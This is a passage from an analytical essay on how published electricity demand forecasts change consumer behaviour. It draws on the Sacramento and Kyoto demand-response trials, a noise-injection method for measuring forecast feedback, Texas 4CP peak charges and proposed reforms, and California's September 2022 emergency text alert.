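The paper suggests several reasons why people might use less electricity at hours when it is cheap. A household might set its thermostat higher every weekday to avoid thinking about each event, or get used to running the dishwasher late. It might also fear missing an alert. The trial did not test these explanations.

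A baseline from before the programme avoids most of this spillover, but it becomes outdated as households change. In the Sacramento trial, it had a smaller average bias than the 4-in-5 method, but at the last event its estimate of the saving for automatically enrolled households was 0.68 kW, compared with a randomised estimate of 0.15 kW. Overall, it was no more accurate than the 4-in-5 method for these households and somewhat more accurate for those who joined by choice.

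Automation can bias the result in the opposite direction. *The Mitigating Effect of Strategic Behavior on the Net Benefits* (Lang and Okwelum, 2014) studied 294 air-conditioning units in California that the utility PG&E could control remotely. During events in summer 2007, PG&E raised thermostat settings or limited how long compressors ran. Use fell 21% during events but rose 14% in the hours before and after them. Under the 4-in-5 method, extra cooling before an event would raise the baseline and overstate the saving.

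This study was not randomised and had no control group, so Lang and Okwelum predicted each unit's use from its behaviour on other days. PG&E was testing its equipment and called events on mild days as well as hot ones, so there were comparable days without events. As a check, Lang and Okwelum applied their method to such days and found no change in use.

How serious the Sacramento bias is depends on what a forecaster wants to know. Todd and colleagues distinguish the effect of the whole programme, which they measured, from the effect of calling an event once the programme is in place. Automatically enrolled households saved about 0.15 kW at peak hours even on the comparison days. If they would have saved the same amount on event days without an event being called, calling one added only about 0.19 kW of their 0.34 kW saving. A higher thermostat setting may save more on hotter days, which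 would make the added effect even smaller.

A forecaster needs the added effect to predict tomorrow's load, because recent load data already include the everyday saving, but needs the full effect to estimate the load without any programme. In the example with a no-response load of 80 GW, customers cut 2 GW when the forecast is 80 GW. If a baseline captured only 39% of that cut, the estimated no-response load would be about 78.8 GW, and the estimate of k, the cut per gigawatt of forecast above 76 GW, would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5. The bias could be quite different for factories, which use electricity very differently from Sacramento households.

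### Appeals and prices in Kyoto

A warning can change people's behaviour even if they aren't paid to respond. In *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018) compared appeals to use less electricity with high prices among 691 households in Kyoto prefecture, Japan. They randomly assigned 154 households to receive appeals, 384 to face high prices and 153 to a control group. Every household received a smart meter, a display showing its electricity use and about $240 for participating.

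Ito and colleagues scheduled an event whenever the forecast high for the next weekday was above 31°C in summer or below 14°C in winter. At 4 pm the day before each event, the appeal group received a message asking them to use less electricity during three hours of the event day. The price group learned that electricity would cost 65, 85 or 105 cents per kilowatt-hour in those hours instead of about 25 cents. The order of the three prices was randomised within each set of three events, so the highest price did not always fall on the hottest day.

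| | Average cut in summer | Average cut in winter | Over repeated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 3.1% | 3.2% | 8% at first, then indistinguishable from zero |
| High price | 15.4% | 15.9% | Little fading |

In a Japanese summary of the work, Ito and colleagues say that the effect of appeals fell close to zero after several events, but that a break of about three months before the winter events restored it to its original level. High prices continued to reduce electricity use through 15 summer and 21 winter events, and the households that had faced them kept using less after the prices ended. In a follow-up survey, those households reported changes in how they used their appliances, but the researchers found no statistical evidence that they had bought more efficient ones.

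The estimated effect of appeals in winter has a standard error of two percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. The households were also all volunteers. Ito and colleagues wrote to 40,710 customers and ended up with 691 households, although these resembled a random sample of local households in income, electricity use and most other measured characteristics.

Because the response fades with repeated appeals, a forecaster who assumed the average 3% cut for every appeal would underestimate the response to the first appeal of the summer and overestimate the response to later ones. The basic theory of performative prediction cannot represent this fading because it does not account for how past events affect the current response.

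### The payment and the forecast

In the Sacramento and Kyoto trials, a forecast triggered the events, and the researchers varied what households paid or were told once it had. They did not randomise the forecast itself. On a Kyoto event day, all three groups experienced the same weather and could read the same weather forecast, so the 15% cut is the effect of a high price together with an alert about it.

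The appeal comes closer to isolating the effect of a forecast, because those households' only financial gain from using less electricity was a lower bill at the normal price. Before the trial, Ito and colleagues had told them that electricity would be scarce on event days. But the message also asked people to save electricity, so a plain forecast of high demand might have had less effect.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the payment by putting every household on the same tariff and randomly choosing which ones receive the forecast. This would be unfair if some households had to pay a high price without knowing about it. A fairer version would alert every household but randomly give some a day's notice and others an hour's, which would measure the effect of forecasting earlier.

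The Kyoto design also shows little about how the response changes with the forecast. A household received the same type of message whether the forecast was 32 or 36 degrees. The trial therefore measured a fixed response that begins at a threshold, like the 3 GW of contracts in the earlier example, rather than a gradual response such as k. Measuring k would require varying the published number itself. Raising the price from 65 to 105 cents increased the cut in summer use only modestly, from 14% to about 17%.

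### Adding noise to a published forecast

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose a way to measure a forecast's effect without switching the forecast off. They add a small random amount to each prediction before releasing it, then check whether later predictions move with the added noise. They designed the test for a search engine in which many models feed into one another, so engineers could not list every possible feedback route. Grid operators have a similar difficulty with customers who cut their electricity use without being asked.

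A grid operator could adapt the test as follows:

1. Each day, calculate the load forecast as usual, then toss a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 1 GW.
2. Publish the altered number and keep a record of both the original forecast and the noise.
3. Use the original forecast and the weather to estimate the load to expect on average, and subtract this from the metered load.
4. Fit a straight line to see how the remaining difference changes with the noise.

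The weather, holidays and power station failures do not depend on the coin toss that decides whether the operator adds a gigawatt to the published forecast. If load is consistently lower on the days when the operator adds it, people or machines must have reacted to the published number.

In the 80 GW example, the operator would publish either 81 or 79 GW. With k = 0.5, customers cut 2.5 GW in the first case and 1.5 GW in the second, so the load is 77.5 or 78.5 GW. Raising the published forecast by 2 GW lowers the load by 1 GW, so the slope is −0.5, which equals −k.

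Wager and colleagues look for the effect in the system's next prediction. On a grid, metered load would usually be a more sensitive measure. If k = 0.5 and tomorrow's forecast rises by 0.4 GW for each extra gigawatt of load today, a gigawatt of noise added to today's forecast changes today's load by 0.5 GW but tomorrow's forecast by only 0.2 GW.

### How many hot days the test needs

Wager and colleagues derive the precision of the test. In the load example, their result becomes

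standard error of k = daily error / (size of the noise × √number of days).

The daily error is the standard deviation of the load around the value the operator would expect from the weather and the original forecast. The size of the noise is also a standard deviation. It is 1 GW when the operator adds or subtracts 1 GW with equal probability.

The test has an 80% chance of detecting k at the usual 5% significance level if the true value of k is about 2.8 times the standard error. If the daily error is 1.5 GW, or just under 2% of the load, then with 1 GW of noise and k = 0.5 this takes (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.5)², or about 71 hot days. At 20 hot days a year, the test would last about three and a half summers. The table shows how the number of days depends on these assumptions.

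| Daily error | Noise of 0.5 GW | Noise of 1 GW | Noise of 2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 126 days | 32 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 GW | 283 days | 71 days | 18 days |
| 2 GW | 502 days | 126 days | 32 days |

The formula is only approximate for the shortest tests. It also assumes that errors on different days are unrelated, but a heatwave can cause similar errors for several days in a row.

Search engines have far more data. Wager and colleagues ran a pilot study with about 100,000 records from a search engine's logs, using half of them to simulate feedback. They recovered the general shape of the feedback even though the simulated feedback violated one of the method's assumptions. They did not run this study as an experiment on people using the search engine, and they report no trial on a power grid.

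They also say that the noise can generally be smaller than a model's natural error, so the test need not disturb the system much. Keeping the noise that small is easier with 100,000 predictions than with 20 hot afternoons a year. An operator that publishes separate forecasts for ten zones could randomise each one independently and get ten comparisons a day. Comparing zones on the same day would also cancel errors that affect them all. But this works only if customers react to their own zone's forecast, and large users who want to avoid a system-wide peak would watch the system total.

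The test can also miss a large response. In the earlier example with a fixed 3 GW cut at 78 GW, published forecasts of 79 and 81 GW both trigger the contracts, so the load is the same each time and the operator would find no feedback, even though its forecast had caused the cut. The test can detect this kind of response only on days when the added noise moves the published forecast across the 78 GW trigger.

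Even a precise estimate of k is not enough to calculate the no-response load. Wager and colleagues note that their method cannot determine the overall level of the feedback, only how it changes with the prediction. For example, the loads of 77.5 and 78.5 GW fit a no-response load of 80 GW with customers who start to react at a forecast of 76 GW, but they fit equally well with a no-response load of 81 GW and customers who start to react at 74 GW. A control group that does not receive the forecast would help to distinguish these cases.

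### Random errors in a safety forecast

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) explains that more noise gives a better measurement of the feedback but makes the published forecast less accurate while the test lasts. When a higher forecast leads customers to use less electricity, the loss of accuracy is larger than the noise itself. If the operator would otherwise publish the correct forecast of 78.67 GW, adding 1 GW of noise makes customers cut their load by another 0.5 GW, so the forecast is 1.5 GW too high.

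Halving the noise cuts the extra squared error per day to a quarter, but the test then takes four times as many days, so the total is the same. A long test with little noise is better if large errors are disproportionately dangerous. They probably are on a grid, since a small shortfall may use up some of the reserves while a large one can lead to blackouts.

An operator could protect its own decisions by using the original forecast to choose which power stations to start, but other companies would still rely on the altered forecast it published. A retail supplier might buy too much power for the next day, and a generator might start a plant that nobody needs. If customers learned that the operator was altering its forecasts, they might also take genuine warnings less seriously.

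Chamandy and colleagues describe adding the noise in secret. In an electricity market, anyone who knew each day's random draw could use that inside information to trade against companies relying on the published forecast. An operator could reduce the deception by announcing that it sometimes alters its forecasts, without saying when. The test would then measure how people react to forecasts they know are sometimes altered, and they may react less strongly than they do now.

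The operator could also choose between adding nothing and adding 2 GW, so that it never publishes a forecast below its own estimate. The two possible forecasts are still 2 GW apart, so the test is as precise as when adding or subtracting 1 GW. In the 80 GW example, the published forecast would be 80 or 82 GW and the load 78 or 77 GW. On half of the test days, customers would cut an extra gigawatt only because of the experiment, and the operator would have to justify these cuts to them and to its regulator.

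## Peak charges in Texas, Ontario and Great Britain

Every summer, large electricity users in Texas try to predict and avoid coincident peaks, like the users in the simulations. Unlike the Sacramento and Kyoto households, together they reduce demand enough to move the peak they are trying to predict. This makes Texas a test of self-influencing forecasts on a whole grid, though one without a control group.

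### What one quarter-hour costs

The Texas rule is called 4CP, for four coincident peaks. After each month from June to September, ERCOT identifies the 15-minute interval in which system load was highest. A large customer's transmission charge for the following year depends on its average load in those four intervals. The rate in 2025 was $68.55 per kilowatt per year, according to *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (Collins, 2026), a paper for ERCOT's board that includes an assessment by the consultancy Charles River Associates.

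A user with a constant load of 100 MW pays 100,000 kW × $68.55, or about $6.86 million, if it runs through all four intervals. If it shuts down for three but runs through the fourth, its average is 25 MW and it pays $1.71 million. It used 25 MWh in that 15-minute interval, so the transmission charge was $68,550 per megawatt-hour. By comparison, wholesale prices in the central zone of Texas exceeded $200 per megawatt-hour in only 0.5% of intervals in 2025. The energy company NRG puts the possible saving at $10,000 to $21,000 per megawatt per interval, depending on the local utility, which would be $1 million to $2.1 million per interval for this user.

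Such a high charge means some users can afford to respond to false alarms. A Bitcoin miner that loses $100 for each megawatt-hour it doesn't use would lose $30,000 by shutting down 100 MW for three hours. That is worthwhile if the chance of the month's peak falling in those hours is above 1.75%. For a factory that loses $2,000 per megawatt-hour, the chance would have to be above 35%. The miner can therefore respond to dozens of warnings in a summer and still save money, while the factory needs a good forecast.

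Households generally pay for transmission by the kilowatt-hour, so they have no reason of their own to watch for peaks. But the municipal utilities and cooperatives that serve some of them pay 4CP charges, and many run programmes to cut customers' load when a peak looks likely.

### The peak of June 2024

ERCOT's final meter data showed that the June 2024 peak came at 17:45 on Sunday 30 June. By then, most large users thought the month's peak had already come, on Thursday 27 June, according to Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*. Many still cut their load at peak hours over the next few days, but on that Sunday, with Dallas close to 38°C, nearly all the large flexible loads that Grid Status examined kept running.

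Users had believed that coincident peaks did not happen at weekends. Grid Status, which sells data for tracking these peaks, also suggests that five or six days of high alert had made them less attentive. Newer companies, some with very large loads, may not have had enough staff to follow repeated alerts.

Users' forecasts affected the result on both days. They cut their load on Thursday because they expected a peak, which lowered that day's peak, and their decision to keep running on Sunday, when they expected none, raised Sunday's. In the load figures that ERCOT uses for the charge, Sunday's peak was only 230 MW higher than Thursday's. ERCOT's survey of demand response, which Collins's paper reproduces, shows cuts of at least 2,500 MW between 4 and 5 pm on the Thursday. That is about ten times the gap, although the survey hour may not match the expected peak interval exactly. If nobody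 had reacted on either day, Thursday would almost certainly have been the peak, so the belief that the peak had passed was self-defeating.

A 100 MW user that ran through the Sunday interval added about $1.7 million to its bill for the following year. Grid Status calculates that most of the facilities probably still saved large amounts over the summer, because those that were online cut their load in the other three intervals.

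### Battery charging and the billed peak

Real-time data gave users little warning on the Sunday. The interval that became the June peak ranked only 33rd by the load that ERCOT reports in real time. The real-time load includes the electricity that batteries store to sell later, but the load used for 4CP excludes it, along with exports over ties to other grids and a few smaller items.

Batteries were charging at more than 500 MW during the expected peak on Thursday 27 June, but at only 63 MW during the actual peak on Sunday 30 June. Subtracting the charging put Sunday's load 230 MW above Thursday's. If the other adjustments were small, Thursday's real-time load must have been more than 200 MW higher than Sunday's, so anyone comparing the two days by real-time load would have picked the wrong day as the peak.

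Until then, real-time load had been a good guide. From 2016 to 2023, 78% of 4CP intervals (25 of 32) were also the month's highest by real-time load, and none ranked lower than fourth. In 2024, the August 4CP interval ranked first, those in July and September ranked third, and the one in June ranked 33rd.

Texas has since added many more batteries. In the first two weeks of June 2024, batteries charged at 600 MW or less in 90% of the intervals when they were charging. A year later that threshold was 1,600 MW. They often charge in the late afternoon, when total load is near its peak, because plentiful solar power keeps prices low until evening. Their owners sell the power after sunset, when prices rise.

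Large users' cuts can also cause batteries to charge. If many users switch off within minutes, the grid briefly has too much power. ERCOT then calls on "regulation down", a service in which generators reduce output or loads increase consumption. Batteries now provide much of this service. Grid Status found signs of this on one June evening, when the cuts and ERCOT's balancing response both seemed to shape the peaks in real-time load. A user who watched only real-time load would see part of the drop disappear, although the load that counts for 4CP had fallen.

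The June case also shows why backtests of peak predictors can be misleading. A backtest would mark a model right for naming 30 June and wrong for naming 27 June. But if a widely used service had warned everyone about 30 June, users would probably have cut far more than 230 MW that day, and 27 June would have remained the peak.

Such a score should also count false alarms, because a service that warns its customers every hot afternoon will never miss a peak. ERCOT's survey lists seven days in June 2024 on which customers cut at least 2,500 MW in the late afternoon, and the month's peak did not fall on any of them.

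### How much load users cut

The survey lists 24 such days in the summer of 2024, although only four intervals counted towards the charge. The average cut between 4 and 5 pm on those days was 3,509 MW, and the largest was 4,949 MW. Programmes in areas where retailers compete accounted for 2,436 MW of the average, and the 4CP programmes of municipal utilities and cooperatives for 1,019 MW, leaving very little for other kinds of demand response. The average cut is a little over 4% of the average 4CP load in 2025, which was 80,860 MW.

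These figures are ERCOT's estimates. Customers made large cuts on all five weekdays from 24 to 28 June, so a baseline based on each customer's most recent weekdays would be too low by the end of that week, as it was for the Sacramento households. The average is also for days with unusually large cuts, so it does not represent the response on every hot day.

In the same survey, customers cut much less later in the day, averaging 1,331 MW in the hour when net load (load minus wind and solar output) peaked. That peak usually comes between 7 and 9 pm on these days, when ERCOT is most likely to run short of power. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the 24 days were chosen for their large afternoon cuts. But ERCOT found the same pattern on 20 June 2023 in a sample of households with remotely controlled devices, mostly thermostats. Their retailers cut the group's load by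 25% between 4 and 5 pm and by 3.45% between 7 and 8 pm, when net load peaked.

### Forecasting the users' forecasts

An operator that expects demand to fall by 3,500 MW on some afternoons and not others has to forecast the users' behaviour as well as the weather. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) describes ERCOT's machine-learning system for large flexible loads, which are mostly Bitcoin and other cryptocurrency miners. ERCOT trains the models at the start of each day. They produce hourly forecasts up to a week ahead, and a forecast in five-minute steps for the next two hours that is updated every five minutes.

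The models have to account for miners' reactions to both 4CP charges and prices. From June to September, miners can cut their load deeply from early afternoon to avoid 4CP charges. In other months, their daytime load varies little, but they may cut it sharply in the evening, as solar output falls and prices rise. ERCOT combines several models and found that better price forecasts improved the load forecasts. Deep-learning models also predicted some extreme weather situations accurately.

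ERCOT has also developed a statistical model using data from January 2023 to May 2025. It groups past hours by how much spare generation the grid had, then calculates how much load flexible users cut in each group. To allow for growth, it measures their load relative to their estimated total capacity.

For 4CP, Butler says that the model should predict when the market thinks a peak will occur, which may not be when it does occur. The method works as follows:

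1. Combine the actual load so far, the latest seven-day load forecast and last year's load, scaled up for growth.
2. Find the 11 days with the highest load in this record.
3. If any of the coming seven days is among the 11, replace its normal forecast of flexible load with a curve based on past days when users responded strongly.

This is a response-aware forecast, and the rule correctly allows for users responding on many more days than the four that count. But the rule identifies those days by load alone, so a hot Sunday such as 30 June 2024 could rank among the 11, and the model would then predict a large cut that most users did not make. The model would need inputs for weekends and for users' belief that the month's peak had already passed.

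Butler reports that the statistical model is more accurate at shorter forecast horizons and that its 4CP results could be better. Neither statement shows how large the errors are. In June 2025 ERCOT was still planning to study the days with high errors and to add the model to its operators' tools.

### A planning assumption that depends on the charge

ERCOT also builds the response into its long-term forecasts. Its *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) assumes that large flexible loads, then about 3,700 MW, fall to 50% of their usual level during coincident-peak hours from June to September and to 15% during the hours when net load peaks. These are cuts of about 1,850 MW in the afternoon and 3,145 MW in the evening. ERCOT based this pattern on observed behaviour.

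The evening figure seems to conflict with the survey, in which all demand response averaged only 1,331 MW at the net-load peak. The two sources cover different years, and the survey may miss miners who respond to prices outside any programme. Collins's paper describes loads that often switch off by themselves when the price exceeds about $70 per megawatt-hour.

A change in the charge would probably affect the two halves of the assumption differently. Evening prices would still give miners a reason to stop when net load peaks. On a sunny afternoon with low prices, the 4CP charge may be their only reason to stop. If the charge were removed without a replacement, up to 1,850 MW of mining load, about 2% of the August 2025 peak, could return at the hour of the system peak.

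The response of other users could cause a larger error. ERCOT's main econometric model forecasts ordinary load from weather, the calendar and the number of customers, and uses load data from January 2019 to May 2024. ERCOT says that using only about five recent years lets the model reflect price-responsive load, among other things. Factories that switched off at 4CP peaks in those years lowered the recorded load that the model learned from.

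ERCOT randomly assigns 60% of the data to building its forecasting models, 30% to choosing among them and 10% to a final test. All three sets come from years when 4CP was in force, so a model can pass the test and still underestimate summer peaks after 4CP changes.

### Two other peak charges

Ontario and Great Britain have both used similar charges and removed much of the incentive. Under Ontario's Industrial Conservation Initiative, participating businesses pay a share of the Global Adjustment, a charge that mainly covers the difference between market prices and what the province has promised to pay generators. Each business's share depends on its load during the five hours of highest demand, each on a different day, in a year that starts in May.

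Texas uses one peak from every summer month, even a mild one. Ontario's five peaks can all come from one heatwave, and a mild month may contain none. A user in Toronto therefore has to judge whether today will end up among the year's five highest days, while a user in Houston only has to compare today with the rest of the month.

In 2020, during the pandemic, Ontario let participants keep their existing shares for a year, so they gained nothing by cutting their load at that summer's peaks. Comparing that summer with those before and after could show how much load the incentive normally removes. But the pandemic closed factories and kept people at home, so an analyst would have to separate those effects from the effect of the missing incentive.

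Great Britain's peaks come in winter. Large users paid for the transmission network according to their load in the Triads, the three half-hours of highest demand from November to February, with at least ten clear days between them. The spacing prevents a single cold spell from supplying all three. From April 2023 the regulator, Ofgem, moved most of this charge into fixed amounts that users cannot reduce by switching off at the peak. The rest, which varies by region, still depends on the Triads.

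If the charge caused the winter cuts, most of them should have disappeared from the winter of 2023–24 onward. A model trained on earlier winters would then have predicted evening peaks that were too low. But a simple comparison of winters before and after the reform would also pick up other changes. Energy prices rose steeply in 2022, and that November the grid operator began paying households and businesses to use less at times that could overlap with Triads. Small generators had already lost, in steps from 2018, much of their payment for running at Triads.

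Comparing regions offers a better test, because southern England and Scotland went through the same energy crisis. The regional part of the charge is positive in southern England and zero in Scotland, so users in the south still have some reason to avoid Triads. If users in Scotland stopped cutting their load at likely Triads and similar users in the south continued, the charge would be the most likely explanation.

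### The Texas commission's review

Texas is now considering a similar change. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas to examine whether 4CP makes all users contribute appropriately and to amend its rules by 31 December 2026. The commission's staff published a draft report on 16 March 2026. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026), staff found that 4CP ignores winter shortages and that a 15-minute interval probably gives too narrow a price signal. They also found that some large users avoid charges without reducing the costs they cause by a matching amount.

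Staff linked the problem to the growth of renewable power. Summer load peaks used to coincide with high energy prices, so a user who cut load to avoid a transmission charge also helped when power was scarce. The highest prices now tend to come in the evening, as solar output falls.

In July, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Rulemaking to Update Wholesale and IOU Retail Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026) proposed replacing 4CP with 12CP, which uses one peak per month from October to September, measured over 30 minutes.

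At the present rate, a 100 MW user that failed to cut its load during one of the 12 peaks would pay about $570,000, a third of the cost under 4CP. The actual figure would be somewhat higher, because peaks outside summer are usually lower and the same total cost would be divided by a smaller load. Under 12CP, the miner from the earlier example would shut down for three hours if the chance of a peak were above about 5%, compared with 1.75% under 4CP. That threshold is still low, so with 12CP alone, flexible users would still have a strong reason to cut load when they expect a peak, and they would do so all year.

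The proposal's minimum billing demand would affect behaviour more. A large customer covered by the rule would pay for at least a minimum load, based on its contracted peak demand or its own highest demand, regardless of how much it drew at the system peak. If the minimum for the 100 MW user were 100 MW, shutting down at the peak would not reduce its transmission charge. ERCOT would add the difference between the minimum and the metered load to the local utility's total, so the utility's other customers would not benefit from the cut either.

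Staff's draft report had suggested such a minimum for 10 to 15 years, and the July proposal extended it to 20 years. The commission also asked whether the minimum should decline over time or be a weighted average of contracted and measured peak demand. With equal weights, failing to cut demand during one of the 12 peaks would cost the 100 MW user about $285,000, so half of the incentive would remain.

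The commission asked for comments by 11 August. Its staff later filed further changes, which would make explicit a deadline for utilities to move to 12CP. Ring reports in *Latest Texas PUC Staff Transmission Cost Recovery Rules* that these were revisions to the proposal, not yet a draft for adoption. On 5 November, staff also requested comments on a standard connection contract that calculates minimum billing demand from contracted peak demand, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

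If the commission adopts 12CP, ERCOT's forecasters will have no record of how users behave when a January or April peak affects their charges. Models that ERCOT retrains daily could start learning from the first few months. The planning forecast, which depends on years of data, would take much longer to reflect the change.

### Lower peaks and who pays for them

Peak charges appear to lower the metered peak. Users cut their demand by an average of 3,509 MW, about the output of several large power stations, without an instruction from ERCOT. Collins argues that Texas needs more demand response because it can be ready in months, while new power stations take years. A lower peak could also reduce the need for transmission lines, which a transmission charge should encourage.

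Cutting load at the peak may not reduce what utilities build. The commission's staff argue that even a large user that can shut down completely at the peak is likely to need substantial network upgrades. The lines near a data centre have to carry its full load at other hours. If the cuts do not reduce what utilities build, they only change who pays for the network.

If users cut 3,509 MW at all four peaks, other customers would pay roughly $230 million a year more. At $68.55 per kilowatt and an average 4CP load of 80,860 MW, the charge raises about $5.5 billion a year. Without the cuts, the average load would have been about 84,400 MW, and users would have paid 4.2% of the total charge on the load they cut. This estimate combines cuts from 2024 with rates and loads from 2025, and assumes that the total cost of the network stays the same.

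Companies on both sides have published larger claims. Kovaleski reports in *Oncor analysis projects $1.2B in Texas residential transmission savings over 10 years* that the utility Oncor estimates its household customers could save $1.2 billion over ten years. But the estimate assumes both the commission's reforms and 60 GW of new large loads to share the cost of the network, so it does not measure the effect of ending 4CP avoidance alone. If only 35 GW arrives, with less investment, the estimated saving falls from about $35 to $15.50 per household a year.

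Three electricity retailers, Base Power, Octopus and Tesla, want households to benefit from avoiding peaks too, and have a commercial interest in this. REPAIR's *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates*, which they filed together, estimates a return of more than $250 per household a year under either 4CP or 12CP. Other customers would pay for part of any household's saving, because the network's cost would not fall as soon as its load did. If automated home batteries followed the same peak forecasts as miners, the peak would become even harder to predict, as in the simulations where users all moved their load to the same hour.

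The criticism that 4CP misses the hours of real scarcity has good support, but applies to some users more than others. ERCOT last called for emergency demand response during a grid emergency on 6 September 2023. That day had the month's highest net load, but the month's 4CP peak fell on another day. Factories, thermostat programmes and municipal utilities that plan their cuts around 4CP may do little on such an evening. Miners often stop anyway because of the price. On 6 September, 60% of the resources in ERCOT's emergency programme, which pays customers to be ready to cut their load, had already cut it before ERCOT instructed them to. Their cuts helped the grid, but an operator who expected the full contracted reduction after the instruction would have counted the same megawatts twice.

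## Public alerts and price forecasts

On 6 September 2022, California's grid operator expected to run short of power in the evening. It asked customers to cut back, and the state then sent a text message to millions of mobile phones. Load fell by more than 2,000 MW within minutes, and the operator did not order rolling blackouts. The state did not randomize who received the message, so analysts have to estimate its effect from a single evening's load.

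### California's evening

California ISO started forecasting the day's peak eight days ahead and gradually raised its forecast, according to its *Summer Monthly Performance Report*. On the day, it expected a peak of 51,145 MW, above the 2006 record of 50,270 MW, and a shortfall of 400 to 3,400 MW between 5 and 9 pm, according to EUCI's *California ISO issues alert due to high energy demand amid heat wave* (2022). The timeline below combines the California ISO report with *Preliminary Analysis of California's Resiliency During the September 2022 Heat Wave* (2022) by Cal Advocates, the office that represents the state's utility customers.

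| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Operator announces a stage 1 emergency, to begin at 16:00 |
| 13:55 | Operator forecasts shortfalls and raises the emergency to stage 2, so that it can call on demand response and backup generation |
| 16:00 | Demand response begins, along with a "Flex Alert", a voluntary appeal to save electricity until 21:00 |
| 16:58 | Load peaks at 52,061 MW |
| 17:17 | Operator declares stage 3, the last step before rolling blackouts |
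| 17:45 | State emergency office sends the text message |
| 17:48 to 18:04 | Load falls from 50,409 to 48,024 MW |
| 20:00 | Operator returns to stage 2 |

The message began "Conserve energy now to protect public health and safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A text asked millions of Californians to save energy* (2022). It was sent because of a forecast. The U.S. Energy Information Administration says that the grid operator declared stage 3 because it expected to run short of energy later in the day. As in Texas, the danger came after load peaked, as solar output fell.

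### How much the message did

Load fell by 2,385 MW between 17:48, three minutes after the message, and 18:04. The operator's chief executive gave a similar estimate the next day, about 2,000 MW over 20 to 30 minutes. But load had already fallen by 1,652 MW in the 50 minutes since the peak, or about 33 MW a minute. At that rate it would have fallen another 530 MW by 18:04 without any message, so about 1,850 MW of the drop was beyond the earlier trend. A small part of that came from a power agency for several cities, which misread the stage 3 alert as an order to disconnect customers and told the cities at 17:53 to shed 46 MW.

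Demand response was also running. The operator had scheduled 1,267 MW of it through the market between 5 and 6 pm, and state and utility programmes outside the market could supply up to 1,216 MW more, some of it from backup generators. If any of these programmes expanded at 6 pm, the change would fall within the same 16 minutes.

To try to remove these other effects, the operator reran its load model with the day's actual weather and rooftop solar output, and corrected the result for the model's errors on similar days. It then subtracted the metered load and the scheduled demand response. The remainder, 1,510 MW between 6 and 7 pm, is its estimate of all voluntary savings, including those from people who were responding to the Flex Alert and would have saved electricity without a text. California ISO says it could not determine the effect of the text itself because it lacked meter data.

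Other days of the heatwave give some idea of how much a Flex Alert saved on its own. From 1 to 8 September, excluding the 6th, the operator's highest estimate of voluntary savings in any hour was 795 MW, and it found none on the 7th. If the Flex Alert also saved 795 MW on the evening of the 6th, the message added about 715 MW.

| Method | Effect of the message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fall from 17:48 to 18:04 | 2,385 MW | Load was already falling |
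| Fall beyond the earlier trend | About 1,850 MW | The trend may have changed, and other programmes were running |
| All voluntary saving from 6 to 7 pm | 1,510 MW | Includes the Flex Alert |
| Voluntary saving minus the most seen on other days | About 715 MW | The Flex Alert may have done more or less on the hottest day |

The methods also cover different periods, a few minutes for the first two and an hour for the others. The operator subtracted the demand response it had scheduled, not what customers delivered. Utilities told state officials that customers were tiring after a week of such calls. If customers delivered less than scheduled, the operator counted some voluntary savings as demand response, and its 1,510 MW estimate of those savings is too low.

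The best evidence that the message worked is how fast demand fell, because neither the weather nor a slow evening decline would remove 2,000 MW in 15 minutes. An effect between 700 and 1,900 MW is plausible. The operator's figure of 1,510 MW was about 3% of load, close to the average effect of appeals in the Kyoto trial, although California's load includes factories and offices as well as homes.

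It is harder to say whether the message prevented blackouts. Cal Advocates found that reserves averaged 9.7% of load during the stage 3 emergency and never fell below 6.2%, above the 6% the operator has to keep. Without 1,510 MW of savings, reserves would have been about three percentage points lower and could have fallen well below the requirement at the worst moment. The operator had already told utilities to prepare to disconnect customers, but it was also importing more than 6,500 MW and might have found other help.

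### What to record as the right answer

The day-ahead forecast was 917 MW below the peak of 52,061 MW, so it must have been about 51,144 MW. A forecaster could also score it against other peaks.

| Peak | Load | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value in the operator's published data | 51,426 MW | About 280 MW |
| Instantaneous peak | 52,061 MW | 917 MW |
| "Reconstituted" peak, with estimated demand response and voluntary saving added back | 52,350 MW | About 1,200 MW |

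In the invented 80 GW example, customers' cuts made a good forecast look too high. Here the forecast was too low, and the cuts hid part of the error. The operator calculates the accuracy of its peak forecasts from the instantaneous load, but in the same report it charts the month's forecasts against reconstituted load.

The reconstituted peak is an imperfect standard for judging forecasts because part of it comes from the operator's own load model. Suppose the model underestimates demand in extreme heat by 1,000 MW. The day-ahead forecast and the later estimate of what load would have been without voluntary savings will both be too low, and the operator will underestimate those savings by 1,000 MW. Since the forecast and the reconstituted load contain the same model error, comparing them mostly tests the weather forecast. The finding that nobody responded on 7 September might reflect this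 kind of error rather than fatigue.

Demand response may have raised the record peak. Cal Advocates places the peak at the height of a "snapback", the jump in consumption that often follows a demand response event. If customers who had cut their use shortly after 4 pm were catching up just before 5, load at that minute would have been lower without demand response. In that case, adding scheduled demand response back to the metered load raises the estimate of no-response load when it should be lowered.

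The correct figure also depends on the decision the forecast informs. An official deciding at 5:30 pm whether to send the message needed to know what load would be without it, while an operator deciding at 5:50 how many generators to keep running needed to know what load would be after it. A useful record of the evening would therefore include the metered load, an estimated range for what load would have been without a public response, and the time of every alert. A model trained on metered load alone could learn to predict a sharp drop in demand just before 6 pm on very hot days, whether or not an alert is sent.

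For the same reason, the forecast of a shortage should not count as a false alarm just because California did not run short.

### Smaller alerts, sent many times

Researchers have more data when a utility sends similar alerts every summer. Metcalf (2025), in *An Informational Nudge to Shave Peak Demand*, studied the municipal utility in Concord, Massachusetts, which emails residential customers the day before a likely peak and asks them to use less electricity during specific hours. New England's grid operator divides the cost of reserving generating capacity among utilities according to their load in the year's peak hour, so Concord pays less if its customers cut back in that hour.

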